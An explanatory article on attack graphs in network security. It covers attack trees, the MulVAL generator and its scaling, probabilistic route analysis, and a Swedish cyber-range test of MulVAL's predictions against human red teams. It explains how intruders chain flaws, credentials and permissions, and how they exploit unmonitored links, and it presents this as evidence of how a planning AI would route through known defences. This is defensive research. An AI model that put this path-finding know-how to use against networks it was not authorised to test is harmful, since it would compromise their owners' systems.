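# Attack graphs and automated path-finding through defended computer networks

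## Networks, attackers and the idea of an attack graph

An attack graph is a map of the steps by which an intruder could move through a computer network. A program computes it from the network's configuration: which machines can connect to which, what software they run, and who may log on to each. An attack path is any route through the map from the intruder's starting point to a goal, such as a database of customer records. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) dates the first such models to the 1990s and compares 70 named varieties. Security staff mostly use attack graphs to decide which weaknesses to fix.

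The same map would serve an attacker just as well. Researchers have studied how reliably systematic search finds a way through a defended network when the attacker knows the layout and the layout does not change. They began with logic programs in the 2000s, later used planning software, and in 2025 and 2026 used AI agents. Their results are evidence about how a capable planning AI would treat a defensive layout it knows.

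### A small office network

In *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Singhal and Ou (2011) work through an office network with a public web server, a database server and a group of employee desktops. Each machine is a host, and a program on a host that answers requests from other machines is a service. The web server runs a service that hands out pages, and the database server runs one that answers queries. Firewalls between parts of the network pass or drop traffic according to rules. In this office, the rules let outsiders reach only the web service, the web server reach the database, and the desktops reach the web server, the database and the internet.

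People and programs act through accounts, and each account has privileges, which are the actions it may take on a machine or in the network. A secretary's ordinary account can open documents and browse the web, while an administrator's account can change anything on the machine. An intruder who takes over a service gets the privileges of the account it runs under. Here the web service runs under a limited account, but the database service's account has full control of its host, so an intruder who takes over the database service controls the whole machine.

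A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what their privileges should forbid. Public catalogues such as the US National Vulnerability Database list the known ones, each with a description and a severity score from 0 to 10, and the software's maker usually issues a patch. Software also contains unknown vulnerabilities, which no catalogue lists and no scanner can look for. Singhal and Ou put the rate of new reports in 2011 at about a hundred a week, and most of those flaws had presumably been in running software for some time before being reported. An attack graph drawn from a vulnerability scan can contain only known flaws, so it understates what a well-equipped attacker could do.

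Intruders who control one machine or account can use it to reach another, which is called lateral movement. For example, an office firewall blocks a stranger's request to the database but allows the same request from the web server, which needs the database to work. An intruder who has taken over the web server can therefore send requests to the database from there, and the firewall will allow them, as it was configured to do.

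### Why a list misses the intrusion

Suppose for a moment that the office has only the two servers, and that a scan finds one flaw on each. The web server's flaw has a severity score of 7.6 and the database's a score of 8.5, so a list sorted by severity puts the database first. Singhal and Ou then attach to each flaw a rough probability that an attempt to exploit it succeeds: 0.2 for the web server, 0.6 for the database. An outsider can get to the database only through the web server and must succeed twice, which gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The top item on the list turns out to add little risk in the place where it sits. (The probabilities are illustrative. Singhal and Ou get them by turning a published difficulty rating of high, medium or low into 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9.)

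The desktops add another route because their web browser has a flaw. To use it, the intruder has to lure an employee to a malicious page, which Singhal and Ou give a probability of 0.8, and the flaw then works with probability 0.9. From the desktop the intruder can attack the database directly, so the whole route succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.43. The database server hasn't changed and its flaw still scores 8.5, but the best route to it is now more than three times as likely to succeed. The list gains only one line, for the browser flaw on a desktop. In a less obvious route, an intruder who controls the web server could plant malicious content on the company's own site, wait for an employee to visit it, and attack the database from that employee's desktop.

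An attack graph records what each step of an attack needs and what it yields. To take over a database, for example, an intruder needs a running database service, a flaw in it and a machine from which to reach it. The step yields control of the host, which another step may need. A program can chain such steps across a whole network, including combinations that no administrator thought of. Some programs store the pairwise dependencies instead of the complete routes, because the number of routes may grow exponentially with the size of the network, while the number of dependencies grows only with its square. Specialists call the resulting graph a logical attack graph.

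John Lambert of Microsoft gave the point its best-known wording in the title of a blog post that Microsoft dates to April 2015, *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*. Lambert adds in the title that attackers will win as long as this is true. In his example, hundreds of employees log on to a shared server. An intruder who controls that server can collect their credentials, meaning passwords or the stored equivalents. Two of the employees administer two other machines. On each of those machines, the intruder can steal another person's credentials, and both of these people administer the asset that the company most wants to protect.

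After the initial break-in, neither of these routes depends on a software flaw. A vulnerability scan could find nothing and both routes would still exist, because every link in them is a permission that somebody granted for an ordinary reason. Path-finding tools for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, groups, computers and permissions, search for routes of this kind.

The attack tree, a forerunner of the attack graph, is a diagram of an attacker's options. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier applied for a patent on it in December 1996 and described it for a general audience in *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999). The attacker's goal is the root of the tree, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. To open a safe, a thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for someone to install it badly. Any one of these alternatives is enough. Other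 branches require several things at once. To overhear the combination, for example, the thief must be listening and must also get the owner to say it aloud. If each elementary step has a price, a set of alternatives costs as much as its cheapest member, and a set of joint requirements costs the sum of its parts. Applying these rules from the bottom of the tree up to the root gives the price of the cheapest complete attack.

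People build attack trees by hand, listing the attacks they can think of and then asking a colleague for more, a process Schneier acknowledged might take months. Singhal and Ou use attack graphs that a program generates from network data, so an analyst can recompute them whenever the network changes. These graphs can still be incomplete, but because of gaps in the data or rules rather than an analyst's fatigue.

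### Knowing the layout, finding a route, carrying it out

Discussions of automated hacking often conflate three tasks that make different demands. One is knowing the layout, meaning the hosts, firewall rules, accounts and flaws that go into the graph. Defenders should have the advantage here because, as Microsoft notes, they can have full information about their own network, whereas attackers have to study it piece by piece. But defenders can easily lose this advantage, since many work from an incomplete inventory or an old diagram while the intruder observes the network as it is.

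Finding a route is a computation on those facts. If the facts are complete and a route exists, an exhaustive search will find it. Some methods are also fast. Singhal and Ou cite work, published by 2011, that generated attack graphs for tens of thousands of hosts within a minute, not counting the time to draw them.

Someone must then make every step of the route work on real machines. According to its catalogue entry, the office web server's flaw lets an attacker crash the program and "possibly" run code on the host, but an intruder needs to run code. The employee may never open the malicious page. Even so, a plain attack graph treats every step as certain to succeed once its conditions hold. Singhal and Ou count this as a limitation and add probabilities to address it, because the graph alone shows which attacks are possible but not how likely they are.

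How well a system does one of these tasks is weak evidence of how well it does the others. Listing every route in a model doesn't show that a program can carry out an attack. An AI agent that makes no progress in an unfamiliar network may plan well but explore badly, or it may know the right next step but fail to carry it out.

A penetration test is an authorized attack on a network to find its weaknesses, and it normally involves all three tasks. NIST's *Measuring Security Risk in Enterprise Networks* (2016) describes the traditional form, in which a "red team" of professionals runs attacks against the machines. NIST calls these exercises effective but slow and labor-intensive. It offers computed attack graphs as an alternative that takes less time and labor, because they need only the results of a scan and nobody has to carry out the attacks.

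Researchers who want to watch attacks being carried out without risking a working business use a cyber range, a network built for practicing and testing attack and defense. They know its full layout, can choose how much of it to tell the attacker, and can reset it and run the attack again. But the builders of a range usually put a route in it on purpose, so a high success rate there is evidence of how well the attacker finds and follows routes, but gives very little evidence of how often real networks contain one.

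### Fixed controls, active defenders and the value of delay

A fixed control is a defense that does not change in response to an attack, such as a firewall rule, a patch or a permission setting. An active defender is a person or system that detects an attack in progress and responds to it. Robert M. Lee, a co-founder of the security company Dragos, made nearly the same distinction in Recorded Future's *Threat Intelligence in an Active Cyber Defense (Part 1)* (2015). His "passive" defenses, such as firewalls and anti-virus programs, add security without consistent input from staff, while his "active" defense consists of people who identify and counter threats. Lee classes automatic systems that cut off suspicious connections as passive, because they can work without a person. For path-finding, they count as active defenders, because they may close a route after the attacker has planned to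 use it.

New America's *The Sliding Scale of Cyber Security* (2015) advises organizations to get their network architecture and passive defenses in order before they spend heavily on active defense. That seems sensible, but an organization partway through the program has fixed controls and few people watching them.

A fixed control that removes the attacker's routes is much more useful than one that only makes them longer. In the office network, every listed route to the database ends with the same flaw in the database service. That step is a choke point, so patching the flaw removes all the listed routes at once, though unreported flaws may leave others. Blocking the desktops from reaching the database instead would remove the 0.43 route but leave the route through the web server open at 0.12.

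Closing a route may not hinder an attacker. One of Singhal and Ou's example networks has three routes from a workstation to a database server, two of them through a file server. The administrator can close either of those two by blocking one remote-login service between the workstation and the file server. The third route goes straight to the database server and is the shortest, so neither change would affect an attacker who plans well.

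Schneier's safe illustrates the same point with money. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner pays that person better, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the thief can switch to threats, which cost $60,000. Strengthening one step therefore raises the cost of an attack only to that of the next-cheapest route. Schneier compares lengthening encryption keys while easier attacks stay open to driving one enormous stake into the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower palisade all the way round would do more good.

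Winn Schwartau, a writer on information warfare, argued in Times Higher Education (2000) that a network is secure only if its protection holds for longer than the defenders need to detect an attack and react to it. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) later built this idea into a formal model with a protection time p, a detection time d and a reaction time r. In that notation, Schwartau's rule is p > d + r. Designers of physical security reason in much the same way. Under a US military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, the total delay from a building's barriers should equal the guards' response time, counted from the first detection, so a wall that the intruder gets through before anyone notices adds nothing to the total.

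Data on real timings are old and sparse, but they do not favor the defender. Farhang and Grossklags found 150 hacking and malware incidents with an exact discovery time in a public database of breaches up to 2016. Discovery took 198 days on average, and victims discovered only about a third of the attacks within 60 days. Only five incidents had an exact figure for how long the intruder took to get data out, ranging from two days to two months. In the four of these that also had an exact discovery time, the intruder got the data out before the attack was discovered.

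Where nobody is watching, d has no upper limit, so no finite delay can satisfy the rule. A longer route still takes more time and money, which may deter an intruder with a small budget or an easier target elsewhere. But it will not stop a patient attacker, or a program that can retry steps all night at little expense, if any workable route remains.

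## MulVAL: computing every route in a network model

For several years, programs that generate attack graphs worked only on very small networks. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) quotes a March 2005 review by Lippmann and Ingols that found no system that had analyzed more than 20 hosts. MulVAL, the tool built by Ou, Boyer and McQueen, handled 1,000. Most of the difference came from changing what a node in the graph represents.

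### Graphs of whole network states

Phillips and Swiler built one of the first attack graph generators in 1998. Each node in their graphs describes the complete state of the network at one moment, including what the attacker controls so far. Each edge is an action that turns one state into another. They reported that the graphs grew very large, and they trimmed duplicate routes. They published no performance figures, so it is unclear how much this helped.

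Sheyner and colleagues (2002) searched for attack routes with a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever violate a given property. Here the system is the network, and the property might be that an outsider never gets full control of the database server. If the property can fail, an ordinary model checker outputs one sequence of steps that violates it. Sheyner and colleagues modified theirs to output all such sequences, which together form an attack graph. Their tool also works backward from the attacker's goal, so it doesn't examine flaws irrelevant to that goal.

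This method becomes impractical as networks grow because there are too many possible states. Each yes-or-no fact added to a network's description doubles the maximum number of states, so n facts allow up to 2ⁿ. *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints results for two test networks. The smaller one has two target machines behind a firewall and takes 91 facts to describe, which allow 2⁹¹ states, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷. An attacker could reach only 101 of them, and the tool finished in about 5 seconds. Sheyner and colleagues then added two machines, four kinds of attack step and several flaws, and made the firewall settings flexible. The description grew to 229 facts, the reachable states to 6,190 and the running time to two hours. Model checking took only 5 minutes of that, and assembling a graph with 68,364 edges took the rest.

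Ou and colleagues tried the same tool on 10 hosts with 5 vulnerabilities each. It ran for about 15 minutes and produced a graph of 10 million edges. The two timings come from different computers and models, so comparing them shows little, but nobody could read either graph.

Much of a state graph's size comes from repetition. Suppose an attacker can directly reach ten machines, each with a flaw that gives control of it. The attacker may control any subset of the ten, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and can take over all ten in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. The state graph contains each order as a separate route, although ten facts, one per machine, describe everything the attacker can gain.

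### An attacker who never loses ground

Ammann and colleagues (2002) eliminated the repetition by assuming monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses a privilege and no successful step makes another step impossible. Taking an available step then never hurts the attacker, so the search doesn't have to go back and consider skipping it.

The search is then simple. The program starts with a list of the initial facts, finds every step whose conditions hold, adds the results to the list, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing new. It never removes a fact. The amount of work is limited because each possible fact mentions only a small, fixed number of things, which limits how long the list can get. For N hosts there are N facts of the form "the attacker controls host A" and N² of the form "host A can connect to host B".

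Ammann and colleagues give their algorithm an upper bound of O(|A|² · |E|), where |A| is the number of conditions and |E| is the number of possible attack steps. (The O means that the work grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets.) Ou and colleagues estimate that both numbers grow with N², where N is the number of hosts, which makes the bound O(N⁶). They call this estimate very conservative. Even so, N⁶ grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ, the number of possible combinations of n yes-or-no facts. Doubling the number of hosts multiplies N⁶ by 64, while doubling the number of facts squares 2ⁿ.

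Some attacks break the assumption. In *A logic-programming approach to network security analysis*, Ou (2005) gives the example of an attacker who crashes a file server and can then no longer use it to spread a malicious program. MulVAL handles this case by assuming that the attacker chose to leave the server running. That is usually reasonable, and where it is wrong, the tool overestimates what the attacker can do. Ou's other example matters more for a defended network. Breaking into one web server may set off an alarm, and the response may block the attacker's next step, which a monotonic search cannot represent.

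State graphs can at least record whether an alarm has been raised. In the smaller test network that Longstaff and Wing reprint, a detection system monitors traffic between the outside world and the two target machines, but not traffic between the machines themselves. Sheyner and colleagues gave each attack step an arbitrary probability of detection and had a program compute the attacker's best strategy. That strategy was to break into the machine that did not hold the database, with a 0.2 chance of going undetected, and to carry out the remaining steps from there, using the unmonitored link. Adding a second monitor on that link reduced the chance of an undetected success to 0.025. The example shows that the search can find and exploit a gap in fixed monitoring.

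### What goes into MulVAL

Xinming Ou, who later wrote the office example with Singhal, built MulVAL at Princeton. The tool relies on the assumption of monotonicity, and its inputs are facts about a particular network and general rules about how attacks work.

Programs supply most of the facts MulVAL uses. A scanner on each host lists the running services, the accounts they run under, the file permissions, the folders shared with other machines and any known flaws. The National Vulnerability Database records whether an attacker can use each flaw from across the network or must already have access to the machine, and what the attacker gains. A network management tool lists which host can reach which service on which other host, so the analysis uses only the combined effect of all firewalls and routers. The administrator specifies who has accounts where, which users are likely to be careless,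 where the attacker starts, and a policy on who may read or change which data. MulVAL treats any access that the policy does not explicitly allow as a violation.

The rules are in Datalog, a simple logic programming language. A Datalog rule has the form

L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₙ

and means that L₀ is true if L₁ to Lₙ are all true. One of MulVAL's rules covers attacks on services. If a service has a flaw that gives control of it from across the network, the service runs under some account, and the attacker can connect to it, then the attacker can run programs under that account. The rule has blanks for the host, the service, the flaw and the account, and the engine fills them in from the facts.

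In 2005 MulVAL had about 20 such rules. None referred to a specific flaw or network, so when someone reported a new flaw, only the facts had to change. Kuang, an earlier security checker for Unix systems, also searched with rules, but it had only a few, and they were written into the program's code.

Several of the rules involve no software flaw. One gives an attacker with full control of a machine the credentials of everyone who has an account on it. Another lets the attacker use those credentials wherever their owners can log on. Together, these two rules generate routes like those in Lambert's example.

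An engine called XSB applies the rules until no new facts follow. It stores each answer in a table, so it never computes the same fact twice and doesn't loop forever when rules depend on each other in a circle. MulVAL records each successful use of a rule, and a second program turns the record into a logical attack graph.

The graph has a node for each fact and a node for each application of a rule. A rule application is an AND node, because all its conditions must hold. A derived fact is an OR node, because any one of the rule applications leading to it is enough to establish it. Facts from the original input are the endpoints, because no rule application leads to them. Schneier's attack trees use the same AND/OR logic.

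### Two ways to alter a file server

Ou and colleagues illustrate the graph with a web server, a file server and a workstation. People on the internet can connect only to the web server, which has a flaw in its web service. The web server can connect to the file server, where the company keeps its web pages. The file server also holds the programs that staff run on the workstation, so that administrators need to update only one copy. The attacker wants full control of the workstation.

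The flaw in the web service gives the attacker a limited account on the web server. From there, the attacker can alter files on the file server in two ways. One way is to exploit a flaw in the file server's sharing service, which would give the attacker full control of the machine, including its files. The attacker can also write to the shared folder without exploiting any flaw in the file server, because the company lets the web server write to that folder.

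Once the attacker can alter the files, they replace one of the shared programs with a malicious version. Someone at the workstation eventually runs it, giving the attacker control of that machine.

In the graph, "the attacker can alter files on the file server" is an OR node with two rule applications under it, one for the flaw and one for the permission. Both depend on the attacker's account on the web server, which is a single node linked to both branches. Patching the file server would remove only the branch for the flaw, so the workstation would be just as exposed. Patching the web server would cut off both branches, at least until someone found another flaw in that server.

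In the dissertation, Ou fixes a version of this network by moving the web pages onto the web server, which then no longer needs the file server, and blocking connections from the web server's part of the network to the internal part. A second run of MulVAL on the new facts found no policy violations.

Attack rules can be circular. An attacker who fully controls a machine can alter its files, and an attacker who can alter its files may be able to gain full control. Both rules are correct, but the attacker must first gain one of these abilities some other way. XSB doesn't loop on such pairs, but the circular links still end up in the graph, where they add clutter and no new routes. In 2006 Ou and colleagues described a way to find these links in time at most quadratic in the size of the graph, but left it for future work.

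### How the work grows with the network

Ou and colleagues prove that MulVAL needs at most O(N²) derivation steps for N hosts. They count the ways the engine can assign values to the variables in each rule. The rule with the most combinations covers lateral movement: an attacker who controls host H₁ can reach a service on host H₂ if the network lets H₁ reach it. With N choices for each host, the engine has on the order of N² combinations to try. The number of rules doesn't grow with the network, so the total is also O(N²).

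Each successful step adds one AND node and a limited number of facts and links, so the graph also grows at most with N². Before adding a fact, the program has to check whether the graph already contains it. Each lookup in a table of about N² facts takes time proportional to log N, so building the graph takes O(N² log N) time.

Ou and colleagues tested the program on simulated networks of up to 1,000 hosts, using a desktop computer with 1 GB of memory. In the hardest case, every host could reach every other host on every port. The program finished the graph for 1,000 hosts but nearly ran out of memory. Its running time grew at a rate between N² and N³, somewhat faster than the theory predicts. They attributed this to slow table lookups and expected a better table to bring the growth close to N².

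The graph was very different for a star-shaped network, in which each outer machine could connect only to a central one. The attacker and the target were both on outer machines. The number of facts in the graph stayed constant however many hosts the network had, because the only route went from the attacker's machine to the center and then to the target. These severe restrictions kept the graph tiny, but the attacker could still reach the target in two steps.

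In an earlier test, Ou timed the reasoning alone, without building the full graph. It took 3.85 seconds for 1,000 simulated hosts and 15.8 seconds for 2,000. Scanning one ordinary machine took 236 seconds. When he ran the scanner on 33 machines around the world at the same time, 29 answered within 15 minutes, and he stopped waiting for the rest. So even with a scanner on every host, collecting the facts took much longer than reasoning over them.

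### Compact graph, countless routes

The number of separate routes can still be very large. Suppose an attack has 20 consecutive stages, with two ways to complete each. The graph contains only 40 alternatives, but a complete route takes one at every stage, so there are 2²⁰ routes, a little over a million. An early version of MulVAL printed each route separately, and Ou and colleagues saw the output grow exponentially on a real network of just 20 machines.

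An attacker needs only one route, not the complete list. A program can find one in the record of derivations by starting at the goal and tracing one valid reason for each fact back to the input. Adding hosts and connections to a network may therefore confuse a human intruder, but it is a poor way to hide a route from a program that has the input facts. The defender doesn't need the complete list either, because removing a fact from the input removes every route that depends on it, though choosing which facts to remove is a separate problem.

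### What "every route" means

MulVAL finds every route that follows from its rules and input facts because XSB is sound and complete, meaning that it derives everything that follows from the facts and rules and nothing else. If MulVAL finds no route, none exists in the model, but one may still exist in the real network if the model doesn't match it accurately.

MulVAL can also produce routes that might fail in practice, because Ou deliberately made many rules generous to the attacker. For example, MulVAL assumes that the attacker already has a careless user's password, and that if the attacker can alter a program, anyone able to run it will do so. Ou leaves it to the administrator to judge whether the routes are realistic.

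Other omissions cause MulVAL to miss real routes. The network facts give only the two ends of each permitted connection, not the path between them, so MulVAL cannot work out whose traffic an intruder could overhear. It also cannot represent a machine that forges its address to impersonate another. Ou left out flaws whose only listed effect is to leak or alter data, because the public databases did not specify which data.

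Ou tried MulVAL on three identically configured public servers in Princeton's computer science department. A scan found four known flaws. Three were in the core of the operating system, and only someone who already had access to the machine could use them. The department's administrator saw no urgency in patching these because he trusted the users and would have had to restart the servers. The fourth flaw was in a software library that the web browser used. MulVAL combined it with one of the other three to show that an outsider could take over an employee's account through the browser and then use the operating-system flaw to gain full control. The administrator had reached the same conclusion and decided to patch the library immediately.

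This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the case was small enough for an expert to solve without the tool. It also doesn't show how often a predicted route works when someone attempts it. Researchers in Sweden later tested this with human attackers.

### Assuming flaws that nobody has reported

Ou proposes hypothetical analysis to account for unknown flaws. The administrator adds an invented fact, such as that a certain program has an unreported flaw or that the attacker already controls a certain machine, and runs the search again.

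He applied this to the network with the file server. When he deleted both known flaws from the input, MulVAL found no violation of the policy. When he then assumed one unreported flaw in the web service, MulVAL found the route to the workstation again. The route relied on the web server's permission to write to the shared folder, which had been a weakness all along.

MulVAL can assume the flaw is in each program in turn, so the administrator doesn't have to guess which one has it. For k unknown flaws among M programs, it tests "M choose k" combinations. With 20 programs, that means 20 combinations for one flaw, 190 for two and 1,140 for three. On a simulated network of 1,000 hosts, the analysis took 12 seconds for one flaw and 273 seconds for two, so the method suits small numbers of assumed flaws.

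Such an analysis shows which programs would open a route if they had a single new flaw, but not how likely that flaw is. An attacker who has found an unreported flaw has an advantage, because they can add it to the model as an input fact.

### Other tools and later rules

*A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) compares MulVAL with two other tools of the same period that also avoided the explosion of states. Topological Vulnerability Analysis (TVA), from George Mason University, links attack steps to the conditions they need and produce, and its running time grows with N³. NetSPA, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, groups machines that the attacker can reach in the same way and merges many links into one. This reduces the growth to N log N, but its graphs contain many loops and are hard to read. Both tools have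 commercial descendants, but MulVAL became the usual choice for research, largely because its code is open and anyone can add rules.

Ou argued in 2005 that a modest set of rules would cover a great deal, because the vast majority of break-ins combine long-known techniques. But the original rules deal mainly with software flaws. *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (Stan, Bitton and colleagues, 2019) adds rules for weaknesses in the way machines communicate. On many local networks, for instance, an intruder can trick other machines into sending their traffic through the intruder's own. The new rules also cover wireless links and the shared cables that connect industrial equipment, both of which the original rules left out. Stan and colleagues wrote a program to collect the extra facts and demonstrated the result on a small test network with both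 office and industrial components.

Tayouri and colleagues searched the literature from 2005 to 2021 and found 938 publications that mention MulVAL. Only 38 of them extended it, and 21 of those defined new rules. Including the original set, they counted 257 rules for attack procedures and another 92 for describing the environment. About two-thirds of the 257 come from three papers: one by Stan and colleagues, one on networked 3D printers and one on machine-learning systems. The total is therefore a poor guide to how well MulVAL covers an ordinary office, where most of the rules for 3D printers and machine learning would never apply.

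## A Swedish test of attack-graph predictions against human attackers

MulVAL finds every route in its model of a network, but administrators need to know which routes exist in the real network. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared MulVAL's predictions for 199 machines with what two teams of human experts managed to compromise. They knew of no earlier test of an attack graph tool against observed attacks. The closest earlier study they found ran MulVAL on seven servers at different times and traced changes in its output to changes on the servers, but it involved no attacks.

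### The exercise of November 2012

The cyber range contained over a thousand virtual machines, which are simulated computers running real software. The 199 targets belonged to eight fictitious organizations, whose networks ranged from a few computers to several segments separated by firewalls. The machines ran common versions of Windows and Linux with the usual office programs, browsers and web software. To give the teams enough to do, the builders left the software out of date, by a decade on some machines.

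Scripts simulated the staff by imitating the recorded computer use of 17 people, except that the scripts clicked every link and opened every attachment they received.

One team came from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, where Sommestad works, and the other from a network unit of the Swedish Armed Forces. The teams had 48 hours to find secret keys hidden in the eight networks, using only public tools and publicly known attacks. They logged 134 attempts to break in and 31 network scans, and they compromised 40 machines, gaining full control of each. Screen recordings of about half the attackers agreed closely with the logs. Sommestad and Sandström mention no active defenders, so fixed controls were apparently the only obstacles.

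MulVAL's input included the network layout, taken from the files used to build the range, and the access rules, taken from the firewalls. Few real organizations have such reliable records. The list of flaws came from Nexpose, a commercial vulnerability scanner. MulVAL then computed which machines an attacker on the internet could take full control of.

### Verdicts and results

| MulVAL's verdict on full control | Taken | Not taken | Total | Share taken |
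|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 80 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 119 | 29% |
| All machines | 40 | 159 | 199 | 20% |

The attackers compromised 6 of the 80 machines that MulVAL had classified as possible to compromise (7.5%) and 34 of the 119 it had classified as impossible (28.6%), so they were nearly four times as likely to compromise a machine in the second group. An administrator who relied on these predictions and secured the 80 "possible" machines would have protected 6 of the 40 that were compromised. A random selection of 80 machines would have included about 16 of them.

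The attack graph predicted 6 of the 40 successful attacks, or 15%. The other 34 were on machines that an administrator relying on the graph would have left alone, and nearly three in ten of all such machines were compromised within two days. False alarms lead to some unnecessary patching, but these misses are more serious because they leave machines open from which an intruder can reach others.

At least 18 of MulVAL's 34 false "impossible" verdicts involve a single Windows flaw, so the test does not show that its verdicts are generally worse than chance. The flaw was catalogued in 2008, but Nexpose had not reported it. The attackers used it to compromise 24 of their 40 machines, and only 6 of the 40 had a "possible" verdict. The builders made the 199 machines from only 88 templates, so many had the same weaknesses. A scanner that missed different flaws could have produced quite different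 rates.

### Tracing the false "impossible" verdicts

Sommestad and Sandström blame two things for most of the inaccuracy: the scanner, and the way MulVAL interpreted the information about flaws.

On all 34 machines, the attackers used one of seven flaws that Nexpose had missed. When Sommestad and Sandström added these flaws to the input by hand, only 7 of the 34 verdicts changed to "possible". This raised the number of attacks MulVAL predicted from 6 to 13, but even these 13 predictions were partly wrong, because MulVAL's routes to full control required an extra step that the real attackers had not needed, such as a second flaw or an administrator account taken elsewhere.

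For the remaining 27 machines, MulVAL now found a way in but not a way to full control. Under its rules, a remote attack gave only an ordinary user's privileges, and full control required another flaw on the machine itself. But each of the seven missed flaws can give full control directly. The US National Vulnerability Database gave six of them its highest impact ratings, but MulVAL did not use those ratings to set the privilege level.

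When Sommestad and Sandström also corrected the privileges, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks. (In their conclusion they write that it predicted all but one, and they don't explain the difference.) MulVAL also predicted all 40 when they left the privileges uncorrected but counted a machine as "possible" if the attacker could run programs on it with any privileges at all. Under that looser standard, however, the vast majority of the machines that the attackers never took were also "possible", so the predictions don't help anyone decide what to fix. Sommestad and Sandström don't report how many false alarms MulVAL produced with the corrected privileges.

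Both corrections also rely on hindsight, because the attackers had already shown which flaws were missing. They are good evidence that the search works when it has the right facts, but they don't show that a defender could have known those facts on the Monday.

An attacker who planned only from the faulty Nexpose results would also have missed the routes that worked on the 34 machines. The teams avoided this problem because they scanned the networks themselves and experimented.

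### What 495,360 routes are worth

Sommestad and Sandström searched MulVAL's graphs to a depth of 60 steps and found 495,360 attack paths, or about 2,500 for each target machine. An administrator would need 344 days of continuous work to spend one minute on each path.

The total number of routes is also a poor measure of how exposed the networks were. Routes multiply with every choice, so many of the half million presumably differ in only one detail. A small network with a few interchangeable steps can have more routes than a large one that is much easier to break into.

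MulVAL also did not rank the routes. Sommestad and Sandström suggest ranking them, for instance by estimated probability of success, as Singhal and Ou do. That could make the list usable, but it would still omit any route that depends on a flaw missing from the input. None of the half a million predicted routes exactly matched an attack that the teams carried out.

### Objections to the test

Sommestad and Sandström argue that Nexpose's gaps alone do not explain the attacks MulVAL missed, since it still missed 27 of the 40 after they had filled the gaps in the scan. They add that researchers promote attack graphs precisely because a scanner can supply the input automatically. They do not expect that another scanner would have done better, and cite a 2011 study by Holm, Sommestad and colleagues. *A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning* compared seven scanners on 28 machines and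 found that automated scans do not identify all the flaws present. Sommestad and Sandström estimate that scanners detect about half.

The reply is convincing about the privilege rule, which is part of MulVAL, but less convincing about the scanning. Holm and colleagues found scans usable when the scanner could log on to the machines, and Ou's original design ran a scanner on every host. Sommestad and Sandström don't say whether Nexpose could log on. A more thorough scan might have removed much of the first error but not the second.

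Scanning remained unreliable in later tests, though. Hyllienmark (2019), in *Evaluation of two vulnerability scanners accuracy and consistency in a cyber range*, compared the reports of Nexpose and a free scanner, OpenVAS, with what was on the machines. Nexpose did better on flaws, scoring 0.78 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false reports. Neither scanner gave consistent results for both software and flaws over three scans. Hyllienmark concluded that neither was good enough for a reliable inventory, even in a range whose owners control every machine.

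Sommestad and Sandström acknowledge that the networks were weaker than an average company's, but argue that this should have helped MulVAL, because scanners and databases have the best information about old, well-known flaws. Their argument seems right, but the weakness does mean that 29% is not an estimate of how often a supposedly safe machine would be compromised in a well-patched company.

The dispute over the word "possible" is harder to settle. If it means only that the conditions for each step hold, as in a plain attack graph, then failed attacks cannot count against the tool, as Sommestad and Sandström accept. The 74 "possible" machines that survived would therefore not contradict its predictions. The 34 false "impossible" verdicts would still count against it, because a single break-in is enough to refute one. Sommestad and Sandström also point out that a tool using the widest sense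 of "possible" would have assumed that an attack from across the network might give full control.

### What a failed attack proves

The 74 surviving machines are weak evidence against MulVAL's routes, because the teams were looking for keys and had no reason to try every route. Against these machines, they typically guessed passwords, sent malicious attachments and attacked web applications, and they rarely tried a dependable attack from one of MulVAL's routes. They scanned some of the machines and then left them alone. Nobody knows how many of the 74 a team would have compromised with another week, so the 8% does not measure how often MulVAL's routes work.

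Holm and Helgeson (2026) show in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* how much test results depend on the attacker. They ran four automated attack programs against copies of the same 56-machine network, in six-hour runs. The most successful program, which their own institute had developed, took over 97% of the machines on average. The second took over 7%, and the other two took over none. An organization that had tested itself with only the last two could have concluded that its fixed controls were working.

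Many steps in an attack graph don't work in practice. Holm and Rodhe (2020), in *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation*, scanned 1,179 machines in a Swedish cyber range, using a scanner that could log on to them, and then tried public attack programs that matched the reported flaws. Before each attempt, they restored the machine to its scanned state and checked that they could reach it. Only 185 of 5,839 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Some of the reported flaws probably did not exist, and the attack programs ran mostly on default settings, which a skilled person would have adjusted. Even so, a route that needs several such steps is much less certain than its place in the graph suggests.

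Success rates also varied widely between flaws. The attack on the 2008 Windows flaw worked in 40 of 53 attempts, the highest success rate of any attack program that Holm and Rodhe tried at least ten times. Nexpose had therefore missed one of the attackers' most reliable steps in 2012, and MulVAL's half million routes may have included many steps that would rarely work.

### Later checks, up to 2026

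Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Swedish experiment, and later researchers have mostly checked predictions without attackers. In *From product recommendation to cyber-attack prediction* (2018), five experts who knew the system reviewed six predicted routes and largely agreed with the tool's ratings. Such agreement is easier to get than a correct forecast, because the experts may miss the same things the tool does.

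*The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes a program that simulates intrusions on attack graphs, but its developers did not test the program's predictive accuracy. To do so, they would need an attacker that follows the same policy in the simulator and in a cyber range, which they consider far from trivial to build. The 2012 exercise avoided this difficulty because it was concerned only with which machines were compromised, not in what order or how fast.

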